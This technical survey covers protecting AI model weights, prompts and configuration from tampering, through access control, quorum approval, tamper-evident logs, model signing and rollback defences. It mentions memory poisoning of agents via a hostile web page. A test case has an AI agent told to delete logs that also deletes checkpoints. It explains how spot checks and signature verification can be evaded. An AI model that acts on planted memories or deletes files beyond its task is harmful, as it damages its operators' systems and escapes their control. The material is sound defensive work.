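The attacker may not need access to the store. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* points out that hostile instructions can persist through stored memory. For example, an agent might read a false claim on a web page that a supplier has changed banks, and save it to memory. The log would then show an ordinary write by an authorised program. A hash recorded when the agent wrote each memory would expose later changes to the store, but not this attack, because the memory was already false when the agent saved it.

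The survey recommends labelling where information came from, keeping different users' memories apart and checking whether entries are out of date. A source label would at least let the software treat a claim from a web page as less reliable than one from the company's accounts department. The software has to record the source when it saves the memory, because it may be impossible to trace later.

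### Why configuration is harder to protect

Unlike finished weights, prompts change often and for good reasons. Anthropic, for example, adjusts Claude Code's instructions before each new model. An alarm for every edit would mostly be triggered by legitimate work. More people also need to make changes. Companies routinely customise chat templates to add their own instructions or safety rules, so a difference from the developer's version is weak evidence of tampering.

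Some configuration is assembled from parts instead of being stored as a finished file. The Grok 3 prompt that xAI published in May 2025, reproduced in Volcengine's *Grok 系统提示词最新完整版* (2025), mentions web search unless someone has disabled it, and memory only if someone has enabled it. Two such conditions allow four different prompts, and ten would allow 1,024. Other code may also add text before the model receives the prompt, as happened with Grok in July.

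### Version control, review, signing and publication

Version control records each edit with its author and date, which makes a bad change easier to find and undo. It doesn't record changes made outside the repository. If an intruder had rewritten Lilli's prompts directly in the live database, a separate repository would still have contained the correct text, but someone would have had to compare the two to find the change.

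Review doesn't help if someone can bypass it, as someone did at xAI in May. Requiring two people to approve each change makes that harder, but reviewers also approve mistakes. Anthropic's reasoning bug passed several human and automated reviews. The company now says it will run a broad set of tests for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and release changes gradually if they might make the model less capable. It also plans to keep testing the effect of individual lines. However, its length limit did harm in combination with other prompt changes, and such harm is harder to find by testing one line at a time.

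A server can also refuse any configuration without a valid signature, preferably one on a manifest that covers all the model's files. GGUF templates generally have no such protection. Fogel (2026) helped propose making them a signable component in CycloneDX, a standard for listing a piece of software's contents, and announced a scanner for suspicious templates. Scanners can miss disguised code. A list of approved templates might work better, because Hugging Face's 1.8 million GGUF files contained only 3,130 distinct templates in April 2026. But a signature on a template or prompt file does not cover text that other code adds later, so xAI could have signed and checked its main prompt in July and still sent Grok the old instructions.

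Publishing prompts lets outsiders find bad changes, as they did in February 2025, but only if the published text matches what the model receives. In the blog post *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison noted that the line about offending people who are politically correct did not appear in the history of xAI's published prompts. xAI updated that collection by hand, and Willison suggested updating it automatically with each deployment. Meanwhile, public attention had turned to a different instruction, which told Grok to assume the media were biased. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported on this deliberate change in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* on the day Grok began calling itself MechaHitler.

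## What makes a change unauthorised

A change to a model's weights or stored configuration is authorised if the organisation set out an approval procedure beforehand, the people named in the procedure followed it and approved that specific change before it took effect, and the change that went live is the one they approved. A change that fails any of these conditions is unauthorised, whoever made it.

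A change made with valid credentials can still be unauthorised. A storage system normally checks only whether a request comes with the right password or access token (a string of characters that software presents in place of a password). It cannot determine whether anyone approved the change.

An authorised change can still be bad. xAI chose to make the update that had Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". An engineer who corrects a spelling mistake in the live system prompt without review has made an unauthorised change, even though it slightly improves the product. The lack of review matters because the company can only know that the edit was harmless if somebody else looks at it.

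The definition works only if there is a procedure for changing the model. If a start-up lets all ten of its engineers overwrite the model whenever they like, a malicious edit breaks no rule. A good procedure also covers emergencies. For example, it might let one on-call engineer restore the previous version alone, as long as two colleagues review the decision the next day.

### Four test cases

| Case | Valid credentials? | Procedure followed? | Authorised? |
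|---|---|---|---|
| A thief publishes a model with a stolen token | Yes | No | No |
| An employee edits the live prompt without review | Yes | No | No |
| An AI agent told to delete old logs also deletes checkpoints | Yes | Only for the logs | No |
| A chief executive secretly orders staff to install a new checkpoint | Yes | Depends on the rules | Depends on the rules |

The first two cases are simple. A procedure gives authority to particular people, and a thief who takes someone's token does not gain that person's authority. The employee may mean well, like the one who changed Grok's prompt in February 2025, but still needs approval.

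Whether the agent was authorised is harder to judge, because people often describe tasks loosely. An instruction to delete logs more than 90 days old plainly does not cover checkpoints. But if the engineer had said "free up some disk space", people could reasonably disagree about what the agent was allowed to delete. Approving a list of operations, such as deleting files in one folder, is safer than approving a goal.

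Whether a change ordered by the chief executive is authorised depends on the company's rules. If they require two reviewers and allow no exceptions, the change is unauthorised even if every employee obeys the order, but if they let the chief executive waive review, it is authorised. Banerjee and Aarne avoid relying on authorisation alone by defining integrity as freedom from "secret or unauthorized modifications", so a secret change counts as a breach even when someone with authority approved it. They point out that senior leaders can often justify unusual access as a business need and may influence the people who review it.

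### The ByteDance intern

One of the best-known cases of an insider interfering with AI training occurred at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. In October 2024, after rumours had spread on Chinese social media, ByteDance confirmed that it had dismissed an intern in August who had "maliciously interfered" with model training. Rogelberg (2024) reports in *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’* that the company called claims of 8,000 affected GPUs (the chips used for training) and losses of tens of millions of dollars "seriously exaggerated", and denied any effect on its commercial projects or large models. The article's headline still puts the damage at $10 million, a figure from the social media posts.

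ByteDance then sued the intern, Tian Keyu, in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), as reported in The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024). It also wanted a public apology and 20,000 yuan for expenses, according to Wang and Jin's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m*.

The court awarded ByteDance 500,000 yuan for breach of contract but rejected its claim for 8 million and its demand for an apology. ByteDance appealed, and the appeal was still pending in October 2026, according to 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026), an article by the technology desk of the Chinese news site Phoenix. An earlier article from the same desk, *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026), cites a ruling seen by Bloomberg that also ordered Tian to forfeit all his wages. Tian says the 500,000 yuan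 covers three years of intern's pay and some of the company's legal costs, so it may include the forfeited wages.

Tian admits interfering but disputes the scale. In a podcast in October 2026, he said he had intervened manually about five times over some ten days, using a program, written with GPT's help, that made another intern's jobs stop or hang. He said he did this because that intern had been stopping other people's jobs, and called his actions a kind of simple justice.

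A document by Tian's former colleagues, three of them named, describes four months of disruption to two projects. One was a research project run by interns on no more than 100 GPUs, and the other was Goku, a video generator that mattered much more to the company. The faults were intermittent, so the team could not easily tell whether the hardware, data, settings or code was causing them. The colleagues say that Tian joined the meetings held to find the cause.

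By the team's account, the discovery was partly luck. On 30 July 2024, a team member looking into a faulty job noticed strange changes to the DataLoader, the code that feeds training data to the model. Login records showed that only Tian and the owner had used that machine. The next day, the team found more suspicious code in Tian's own folder, some of it affecting gradients, the calculations that determine how the weights change at each step.

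The colleagues also allege something close to a model swap. They say an image generator that Tian offered for internal testing as his own project's model was really PixArt, which anyone can download. The software allegedly added the word "City" to every request so that colleagues who tried the same prompt on both models would not get matching pictures. Neither Tian nor ByteDance had responded to the new allegations when 凤凰网科技 published them.

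Even by Tian's account, the interference was unauthorised. He could log in, but nobody had approved what he did, and a fair grievance would not change that. The case also shows that guarding only the saved weights is not enough. If someone alters the code that feeds in the data, the training job will write damaged checkpoints using its legitimate permissions.

### Limiting and dividing access

Least privilege means giving each person, program and agent only the access its work requires. A company first lists everything that can write to each store of models and configuration, then removes any permission that no current task needs. It can also make the remaining permissions expire, so that a thief can use a stolen token for at most an hour, for example, instead of up to a year.

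RAND observes that most uses of weights do not require unrestricted read access, and suggests interfaces that let people use a model without copying it. Even fewer uses require write access. An inference server needs to read a finished model but not change it. An agent should have its own account, with permissions set for the task, because an agent that uses an engineer's account can do whatever the engineer can.

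Some people need to change models, and least privilege cannot stop them from misusing that access. Separation of duties divides the work so that nobody can complete a change alone. One engineer might prepare a checkpoint, a second person test it, a third approve it, and an automated account install it. The settings that enforce this division need the same protection, since an engineer who can edit them could remove the approval step.

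Banerjee and Aarne suggest dividing work on the filters that remove poisoned training data, with separate teams handling separate stages so that no insider understands the whole system. They concede that this slows the work, may produce worse filters, and concentrates power in the few people who still see everything.

### Approval by two people

For approval by two people to mean anything, both must approve the same file:

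1. The engineer proposing the change computes the hash of the new checkpoint.
2. Two other people examine the test results for that checkpoint and each sign an approval containing its hash.
3. The installation system recomputes the hash and installs the file only if it matches both approvals.

Without the hash, the engineer could get approval for a sound model and then replace the file. Banerjee and Aarne also want independent confirmation that the deployed model matches the approved checkpoint, and a record of who approved it, what tests it passed and how the model is meant to behave. Without that last item, an investigator may struggle to say whether odd behaviour was intended.

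A second reviewer helps only if they judge the change independently. If each reviewer misses half of all bad changes, two working independently will together miss a quarter, but the pair will still miss half if the second trusts the first. Even careful reviewers will not find a well-hidden backdoor from test results that look normal.

### A three-of-five quorum

A quorum rule requires approval from a minimum number of people in a larger group. Suppose Ana, Ben, Chloe, Dev and Eva each have a private key, and the server will install a model only if three of them have signed its manifest. Ana signs twice, Ben signs once, and Dev signs last month's manifest by mistake. The server receives four signatures but counts only Ana and Ben, so it rejects the model. When Eva signs the correct manifest, the server installs the model.

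To install a model of their own, a thief now needs three keys. If the chance of stealing any one key is 2 per cent, and the thefts are independent, the chance of getting at least three is:

10 × 0.02³ × 0.98² + 5 × 0.02⁴ × 0.98 + 0.02⁵ ≈ 0.00008

The 10 is the number of ways to choose three keys out of five. The result is about 1 in 13,000, compared with 1 in 50 if a single key were enough. The rule also allows for absences. If each person is unavailable 10 per cent of the time, at least three will be available 99 per cent of the time, but all five only 59 per cent.

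The calculation underestimates the risk if the keys share a weakness. For example, one administrator who manages all five laptops might be able to take every key at once.

### Logs that writers cannot edit

An access log should record who changed which file and when, the file's hash before and after, and the approval that allowed the change. The people and programs making changes should be able to add entries but not alter or delete them, which usually means keeping the log on a separate system with different administrators. Some companies use write-once storage, which Banerjee and Aarne recommend for training data.

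Each entry can also include the hash of the previous one. If someone alters entry 40, its hash will no longer match the value stored in entry 41. An administrator who controls the log could still rewrite every later entry so that the hashes match again. To detect this, the company can regularly send the newest hash to an outside auditor, who would notice that the rewritten log didn't match it.

A log only helps if someone reads it. A simple routine is to compare every recorded change with the list of approvals each day, and to treat any change without a matching approval as unauthorised until somebody shows otherwise.

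Logging every change is harder during training. Banerjee and Aarne consider saving the weights, gradients, random seeds and training data at each step, but expect this to need too much storage. They are probably right, since saving the weights alone over 100,000 steps would take 1,600 terabytes for a model with 8 billion weights at two bytes each. Saving only a SHA-256 hash for each step would take 3.2 megabytes. The hashes would show whether someone had altered a checkpoint after the job saved it, but not whether someone had tampered with the training step that produced it.

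### Which control stops whom

| Control | Thief with one token | Employee who skips review | Agent exceeding its task | Chief executive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | If the token cannot write | If the job requires no write access | If its permissions match the task | No |
| Separation of duties | Yes | Yes | If it cannot approve its own work | Not if staff obey |
| Two-person approval | Yes | Yes, unless the reviewers collude | If both approvers are people | If a reviewer can refuse |
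| Three-of-five quorum | Yes | Yes, unless three signers collude | If the agent has no keys | If three signers can refuse |
| Append-only log | No, but records the token's owner | No, but records the change | No, but records the change | No, but may expose the change |

These answers assume that nobody can go around the control, for instance by writing directly to the disk.

The chief executive is the hardest to stop because they may be able to dismiss anyone who refuses. A quorum helps only if enough signers are independent. If a change needs three of five keys and outside directors hold two, the three employees with the other keys can still approve it themselves. Outsiders would need at least three keys, which would also let them block ordinary releases. A company might accept that for its most important models but not for every prompt edit.

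### What official rules and guidance ask for

Because RAND's framework covers only theft, an organisation could follow all of it without checking that its weights are unaltered. Banerjee and Aarne want NIST to write voluntary standards that would fill this gap.

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance", and it mentions poisoned training data and poisoned pre-trained components. A thief with a stolen token is clearly an unauthorised third party, but it is much less clear that an employee or a chief executive would be. Article 17 comes closer to the definition of authorisation used here because it requires providers of high-risk systems to have procedures for managing modifications, though it does not require two people to approve them.

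These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in listed areas such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had a separate duty to provide adequate cybersecurity. They can show that they do by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Its security commitment covers unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft, so it is mainly meant to prevent weights from being leaked or stolen. Some of its measures also apply to tampering, such as background checks on people who could gain read or write access to unreleased weights.

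The most detailed requirements in the United States are in SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, which is not specific to AI. Its controls include least privilege, separation of duties, approval by two people for changes to selected components, and write-once storage for logs. The catalogue is mandatory for federal agencies and voluntary for private companies. In August 2025 NIST proposed adapting it to AI systems, and in February 2026 it published a concept paper on how to identify AI agents and control what they may do.

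In May 2025, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and American and foreign partners published guidance on AI data security. It recommends hashes, digital signatures on approved revisions, and a signed, append-only record of changes. These recommendations mainly address alteration of the data used to train and run AI systems, rather than of the weights.

| Text | Theft | Alteration | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
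| RAND | Yes | No | Advice |
| Banerjee and Aarne | Not the focus | Yes | Advice |
| AI Act, Article 15 | In part | Yes, by third parties | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Code of Practice | Yes | In part | Voluntary |
| NIST SP 800-53 | Yes | Yes, for computer systems generally | Binding on US federal agencies |
| CISA data guidance | In part | Yes, mainly for data | Advice |

A change that breaks a company's rules may not be unauthorised under criminal law. Banerjee and Aarne say that US prosecutors could use the Economic Espionage Act if a foreign government were involved, and would otherwise probably rely on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. As far as they know, no court has tested the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act on employees who use legitimate access to subvert a model. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that a police officer who searched a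 database in return for money had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use that database. The Act has a separate offence of causing damage, so a court might treat an altered model differently. Until a court rules on this, a company may have a stronger case if its employment contracts require staff to follow the approval procedure. In the ByteDance case, the company's successful claim was for breach of contract.

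## What hashes and signatures prove

A valid signature on a model proves that somebody with a particular private key signed exactly those files. To conclude that the model is safe to run, a customer also has to trust the signer, the signer's security and the program that checked the signature. Signing still lets customers detect later changes to the files without trusting the websites and networks that delivered them.

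### Signing a model step by step

OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) is an open standard that the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, published in June 2025. Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer had helped release the software for it that April. A single OMS signature can cover a model's weights, configuration files and tokenizer (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*).

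Suppose a company wants to release a coding model. Its folder holds a 16 GB weight file, a tokenizer, an architecture file and a chat template. The signing program takes four steps:

1. It computes the SHA-256 hash of each file.
2. It lists the four file names and hashes in a manifest, using a standard layout so that the same folder always gives the same manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with the company's private key.
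4. It saves the manifest, the signature and any certificate in a separate file, called the signature bundle.

The model files stay the same. A customer downloads them along with the bundle and runs a verification program. The program first checks that the signer is one the customer has decided to accept. Then it checks the signature, recomputes the hashes and rejects the model if any differ from the manifest.

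*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper by the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), explains why one signed manifest is better than a signature on each file. With separate signatures, files from different versions can be mixed and each will still pass its own check. For example, an intruder could combine this month's weights with last year's chat template.

If the manifest lists the chat template, changing one character of the template makes verification fail, even if the weights are intact. According to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026), signing only some of the files, such as the weights, is common. Signing the whole release and checking it when the model runs would stop the attack the paper describes, but open model hubs rarely do this because developers expect to edit templates and configuration.

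### Keys, certificates and short-lived identities

The customer also needs to know whose public key they are using. OMS supports several ways to establish this.

| Method | How the customer identifies the signer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Bare key | Gets the public key from the producer | A thief can use a stolen key until customers stop accepting it |
| Certificate | Relies on a certificate authority, which confirms who owns the key | As above, and the authority may issue a false certificate |
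| Sigstore | Checks which account or automated job signed | A thief can sign by taking over the account |

NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* tells users to download the certificate for checking model signatures from the same catalogue service that provides the models. An intruder who controlled that service could replace the model, its signature and the certificate together, and a first-time user's check would still succeed. The check would fail for anyone who had saved the original certificate.

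Sigstore is a set of free signing tools and services. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how these tools avoid long-lived keys. The developer, or the automated job that trains the model, proves its identity through a login provider. Sigstore's certificate authority then issues a certificate that links a new key to that identity and lasts just long enough to sign one model. A public log stores the signature and the certificate. Customers can verify the model years later because the log shows that the signing happened while the certificate was valid.

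Google recommends Sigstore as the default because the average developer does not want to manage signing keys and replace stolen ones. But the developer's account then needs the same protection as a key. If customers accept signatures from any engineer at the company, a thief needs only one engineer's login to sign a tampered model. Accepting signatures only from the automated release job gives a thief fewer targets.

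Sigstore does not suit everyone. In *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025), an interview study of practitioners, one participant doubted that the public service could handle all the signatures their company needed. Others wanted to sign and verify offline, but the log does not work without internet access. Organisations with these concerns can run their own copy of Sigstore or use ordinary keys.

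### What a public log adds

Suppose a rogue engineer signs a poisoned model in the company's name. The company may not find out until a customer complains, unless signatures have to appear in a public log. The engineer then has to log the signature, because customers' software rejects any signature that has no proof of inclusion. Anyone watching the log for the company's name can see a release that the company never made. This depends on somebody watching the log, and customers who install the model immediately may be harmed before anyone reacts.

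A dishonest signer could add two versions of a model to the log and send one of them only to a particular customer, and both would pass verification. The log therefore doesn't ensure that every user gets exactly the same model, although Google says it does. It would show that two versions exist, but someone would have to notice and ask why.

A log entry also does not record how the file reached the customer. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) points out that if a developer signs a file once and uploads it to two registries, the signatures are identical. Investigators who find a bad model can learn who signed it, but not where its victims downloaded it. A valid entry does not show that a model is the latest version either.

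### Hash trees and spot checks

A program has to read a whole file to check any part of it against an ordinary hash. A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, avoids this. The signing program splits the file into chunks and hashes each one. It then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash remains. The producer signs this final hash, called the root.

With eight chunks, a verifier can check chunk 3 using the chunk itself and three other hashes, one for chunk 4, one for chunks 1 and 2 together, and one for chunks 5 to 8. It combines them in order and compares the result with the signed root. Checking one chunk of a 10,000-chunk file takes only 14 other hashes, because each added hash doubles the number of chunks the tree can cover, and 14 doublings give 16,384. If the file is 16 GB, each chunk is 1.6 MB and the 14 hashes total 448 bytes.

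A defender can therefore check a random sample of chunks instead of the whole file. If an intruder has altered m of the N chunks and the defender checks k of them, the chance of detecting the change is about:

1 − (1 − m/N)ᵏ

The term in brackets is the chance that one randomly chosen chunk is intact. With 10,000 chunks and a sample of 100:

- If the intruder altered 100 chunks, the chance of detection is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.
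- If the intruder altered one chunk, it is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰, or about 1 per cent.

The chance that a sample catches an edit depends on how many chunks the edit touches, not how many bytes it changes. The seven-neuron Lazarus edit changes about 172 kB, which could fit inside one chunk. But in the usual file layout, one of the three lists of weights for each neuron is scattered across a block of about 100 MB. The edit would therefore touch roughly 65 to 80 chunks, and a sample of 100 chunks would catch it about half the time. A change to a chat template stored in the same file might touch only one chunk.

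Repeated spot checks are more likely to find a change than a single one. If the defender checks a new random sample of 100 chunks every hour, the chance of finding a single altered chunk reaches 95 per cent after 299 hours, or about twelve and a half days. The samples must be unpredictable, or the intruder could restore an altered chunk just before the defender checks it. Hashing the whole file would find the change on the first check, so spot checks make sense only when a full check takes too long.

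### How fast computers can hash a model

*Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) measured how long it takes to hash a whole model. The largest model tested, GPT2-XL, has 1.6 billion weights and took up 8.6 GB. Hashing it on an ordinary processor took up to 26 seconds, depending on the hash function. At that rate, a 16 GB model would take about 48 seconds, which is acceptable for a server that restarts once a day.

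Their program, Sentry, instead builds a hash tree on the GPU. On an NVIDIA RTX A6000, its fastest method was usually 11 to 269 times as fast as hashing on the CPU. The largest speedup was for GPT2-XL with the SHA3 hash function. The speedup with SHA-256 was smaller because modern CPUs have special circuits for it, but an A100, a data-centre GPU, still hashed GPT2-XL 52 times as fast as the CPU. Signing the result took another 9 milliseconds.

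These figures probably exaggerate the benefit of the GPU itself. The CPU had 64 cores, but Gan and Ghodsi's baseline program hashed each model sequentially. A hash tree would have let many cores work at once. The models were also small by current standards.

Hashing speed matters more to an organisation with many large models. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, estimate that an ordinary processor needs several minutes to hash a 100 GB model, and 50 to 100 hours to hash 10,000 variants of 50 GB each. They expect a GPU to hash a 100 GB model in seconds. Copying the model to the GPU takes about three seconds at the 32 GB per second they cite, but the server has to do that anyway to run the model.

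Sentry hashes the weights after they reach the GPU, so its check also covers changes made on the way there. If the CPU checks the weights and then copies them to the GPU, an intruder may be able to change them in between.

### From a valid signature to a safe model

Five things must be true before a customer can conclude from a valid signature that a model is safe:

1. The hash and signature algorithms are sound.
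2. Nobody else has used the signer's private key.
3. The signer is the party whose approval the customer wants.
4. The verifying program works correctly, and the server runs the same files that the program checked.
5. The model was safe when the signer signed it.

The first four together show that the right party signed these exact files. A signature cannot establish the fifth, the only one about the model's behaviour.

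If an attacker can make a harmless file and a harmful file with the same hash, they can get the harmless one signed and then distribute the harmful one with that signature. The makers of Flame, a spying program discovered in 2012, forged a Microsoft certificate in a similar way. They could do this because part of Microsoft's system still relied on MD5, a hash function that researchers had broken years earlier.

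Suppose a thief copies the company's key on 1 March and the company finds out on 1 June. The thief can sign altered models that every customer's software will accept. The models that the company signed in January are genuine, but the signature alone cannot prove this, because the thief can put any date on a forgery. A public log entry from January would prove that they were signed before the theft. Without one, the company has to find trusted copies of its models, sign them with a new key and persuade every customer to reject the old key.

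Sigstore issues certificates to anyone with a suitable account, so an attacker can validly sign a poisoned model under their own name. A customer who accepts any valid signature therefore gets almost no protection. For this reason, the OMS command for checking a Sigstore signature takes the expected identity and login provider as inputs.

**A compromised verifier.** An intruder who controls the server can replace the verifying program with one that always reports success. Gan and Ghodsi assume this has not happened. NVIDIA recommends checking the hash of the verifying software before installing it, which protects against a tampered download but not against an intruder already on the server. Even a correct check of the files does not cover later changes in memory.

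A signature doesn't prove that a model was sound when it was signed. Google says its guarantee holds only if nobody has compromised the training infrastructure. If a saboteur alters the training code, as the intern at ByteDance reportedly did, the company will sign the damaged model. Similarly, in the attack on the software company SolarWinds, discovered in 2020, intruders inserted their code while the company was building an update, and the company then signed the update. CoSAI incorrectly cites this attack as an example of a leaked signing key.

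Someone could also alter a model between training and publication. CoSAI recommends signing as soon as training ends, and again at publication. NVIDIA signs just before publishing, so its signature would not reveal an earlier change. NVIDIA illustrates its "Signed" badge with a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1. That signature shows that NVIDIA published the copy, but not that it matches Meta's original. A signature on the original weights also does not cover a compressed version, a problem *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) examines.

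A producer can sign other claims, such as the model's score on a test. CoSAI recommends treating each claim as a statement by an identified party. If a claim proves false, customers can stop trusting that party. This makes producers more accountable, but it helps only after somebody discovers the falsehood. CoSAI goes much too far when it says that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability", because if a signed model turns out to contain a backdoor, the signature is good evidence that the producer released it.

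### New attacks on old cryptography

In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, working with researchers in California and France, had found two weaknesses in 1024-bit RSA. *Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, describes both.

One attack targets padding, fixed data that some systems add to a message before signing it to make forgery harder. The padding stops helping if the attacker controls about half of the block or more. The attack improves on the best earlier one by a factor of 1,600, and in a test it needed less than a thousandth of the computing power required to factor the key. It probably does not apply directly to model signatures, which normally cover a SHA-256 hash that would fill only a quarter of a 1024-bit block.

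The other weakness reduces the computation needed to factor many keys at once. After the initial work, each additional 1024-bit key takes about 30 times less computation than with earlier methods. A company that still signed with such a key would therefore be at risk even if no attacker had specifically targeted it. Neither finding threatens keys of 2048 bits or more.

A separate attack from September 2026 matters more to companies that keep their signing keys in special hardware. Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography* reports that the attack cuts the work of breaking a 2048-bit key from 2¹¹² to 2⁹⁰ operations, a factor of about 4 million. Even 2⁹⁰ operations is far too many to be practical. The attacker must also send billions of requests to a device that applies the key to unpadded numbers, as some signing hardware can. Limiting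 requests and raising an alarm when someone exceeds the limit would make the attack much harder.

In December, OpenAI and Anthropic announced in a joint statement that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in cryptography now used on the internet. They named no algorithms, but said that there was no immediate threat to the public and that the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, a newer set of algorithms designed to resist quantum computers. One of these, a signature scheme called SLH-DSA, is built from hash functions, which suggests that the standard hash functions are also unaffected.

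Several cryptographers suspect that the findings concern P-256, an elliptic curve that many signature systems use. Nobody has confirmed this, but Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* announced that from 15 March 2027 Chrome will no longer trust certificate authorities that sign with P-256 keys. Infobae's *Chrome mostrará advertencia en páginas web con ciertos certificados de seguridad* (2026) explains that anyone who broke an authority's key could create false certificates for legitimate websites. Breaking the key of an authority that certifies model producers would likewise let an attacker impersonate any of those producers. Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptography consultant, says in CNA's *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning* that nothing indicates the browser makers believe P-256 can be broken in practice today.

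Chrome's deadline applies to websites, so it will not make anyone replace a model signature. Sigstore's tools have commonly used P-256 keys too. If someone broke that curve, they could work out the private key behind an old Sigstore certificate. A forger would still need a log entry from the short period when the certificate was valid, which makes old keys much less useful. But this protection works only if the log's own signing key is still secure.

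### Re-signing old models

Once forging a signature becomes practical, nobody can distinguish a genuine old signature from a fake by looking at it. Live Trading News' *Post-Quantum Signatures* makes this point about contracts and mortgages, and it applies equally to models. A company should therefore sign its old models again while their existing signatures are still good evidence:

1. Recompute the hashes of each model and check them against the old signed manifest.
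2. Sign the same manifest under a post-quantum scheme.
3. Record the new signature in a log, and keep the old one as evidence of the original date.
4. Set the servers to reject any model without the new signature.

If the company skips the first step, it may put a valid new signature on an altered file. If it skips the last, an attacker can forge the old kind of signature and ignore the new one.

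Cloudflare's *Why we cannot wait for better post-quantum signature algorithms* compares the sizes of several schemes, three of which appear here.

| Scheme | Mathematical basis | Designed to resist quantum computers? | Signature size |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-2048 | Factoring | No | 256 bytes |
| ML-DSA-44 | Lattices | Yes | 2,420 bytes |
| SLH-DSA-128s | Hash functions | Yes | 7,856 bytes |

Cloudflare considers ML-DSA the best all-round choice available. Forging an ML-DSA signature means solving a hard problem about lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions. In late November 2026 Anthropic published a faster way to solve some related problems on a quantum computer. *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, by thezvi, quotes the company as saying that the method is faster only for keys much larger than anyone uses, but that it lowers long-term confidence in this type of lattice.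 New schemes can fail more abruptly. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme then a candidate for a US standard.

A group of more than 20 cryptographers who reviewed the November results advises using the highest security level, combining schemes that rely on different mathematics, and designing systems so that any scheme is easy to replace. Model producers can follow this advice more easily than websites can. A large signature slows every connection to a website, but adding 7,856 bytes to a 16 GB download makes no practical difference. SLH-DSA also takes about 14,000 times as much processor time to sign as ML-DSA, but a producer signs each release only once. A producer could reasonably use both and require both signatures to be valid.

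According to Live Trading News' *Post-Quantum Has a Deadline*, the US National Security Agency wants software signing for national security systems to use only its approved post-quantum algorithms by 2030. A presidential order of June 2026 gives the most important federal systems until the end of 2031 to adopt post-quantum signatures. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to move their own systems earlier, in the first half of 2027.

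### Who signs models and who checks

CoSAI divides model signing into three levels of maturity:

| Level | What the producer signs | What a customer can check |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic integrity | The finished model's files | Who signed them and whether they have changed |
| 2. Chaining and lineage | Each model, with links to the models and other components it came from | Which signed models a fine-tuned version is based on |
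| 3. Structured attestations | Detailed claims about training, tests and compliance | Whether the claims meet the customer's rules |

At the third level, a server could automatically reject a model unless a trusted party had signed a statement about its training data. *Position* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) explores how publishers could use Sigstore to prove properties of the datasets they use. Most current signing is much simpler. OMS mainly provides the first level, although its format can hold extra information.

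NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, and calls itself the first major model hub to offer signing. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues noted in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (2025) that Hugging Face and Kaggle, another model-sharing site, gave users no indication that an uploaded model matched the one its developer had trained. Google said at the time that it planned to build signing into the upload process on model hubs. CoSAI suggests that hubs could also reject uploads with invalid signatures or with files missing from the manifest.

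Signing a model protects it only if someone checks the signature. NVIDIA's badge shows that a signature exists, but visitors still have to download the signature and run the verifying program. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) found that some producers now sign their models but that checking them on the way to the server is still manual. One exception is an open-source tool that Red Hat, a software company, distributes to its customers. It works with Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many servers, and checks the model's signature before the model server starts. Administrators have to label the programs they want it to cover.

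## Old copies that still pass verification

A signature stays valid after the model it covers goes out of date. Suppose a company signed version 1 of its coding model in January and withdrew it in March after finding that it often wrote login code with a security hole. Anyone who kept a copy and has write access to a server can put version 1 back, and the server's signature check will succeed because the January signature still matches the files.

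A signature doesn't show freshness, which means that a valid copy is also the current one. "Current" means approved for use now, which is not always the same as newest. *Timing is Everything* (2026) notes that OpenAI and other providers offer several dated versions of a model at once, so a customer may have asked for an old one. A server needs to check which versions the company approves today, because it can't determine this from the signature or the model's age.

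### Rollback, freeze and mix-and-match

Say the company replaced version 1 with version 2 in March, and version 2 with version 3 in June. Version 3 has a new tokenizer and a system prompt with stricter safety rules. An attacker controls the storage that the servers fetch from and has kept every earlier release, but has no signing key.

| Attack | What the server receives | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback | Version 1, after the server has already run version 3 | The security hole returns |
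| Freeze | Version 2, at every request | The server never installs version 3 and raises no alarm |
| Mix-and-match | Version 3's weights with version 1's tokenizer or system prompt | The model misreads text or runs without the newer safety rules |

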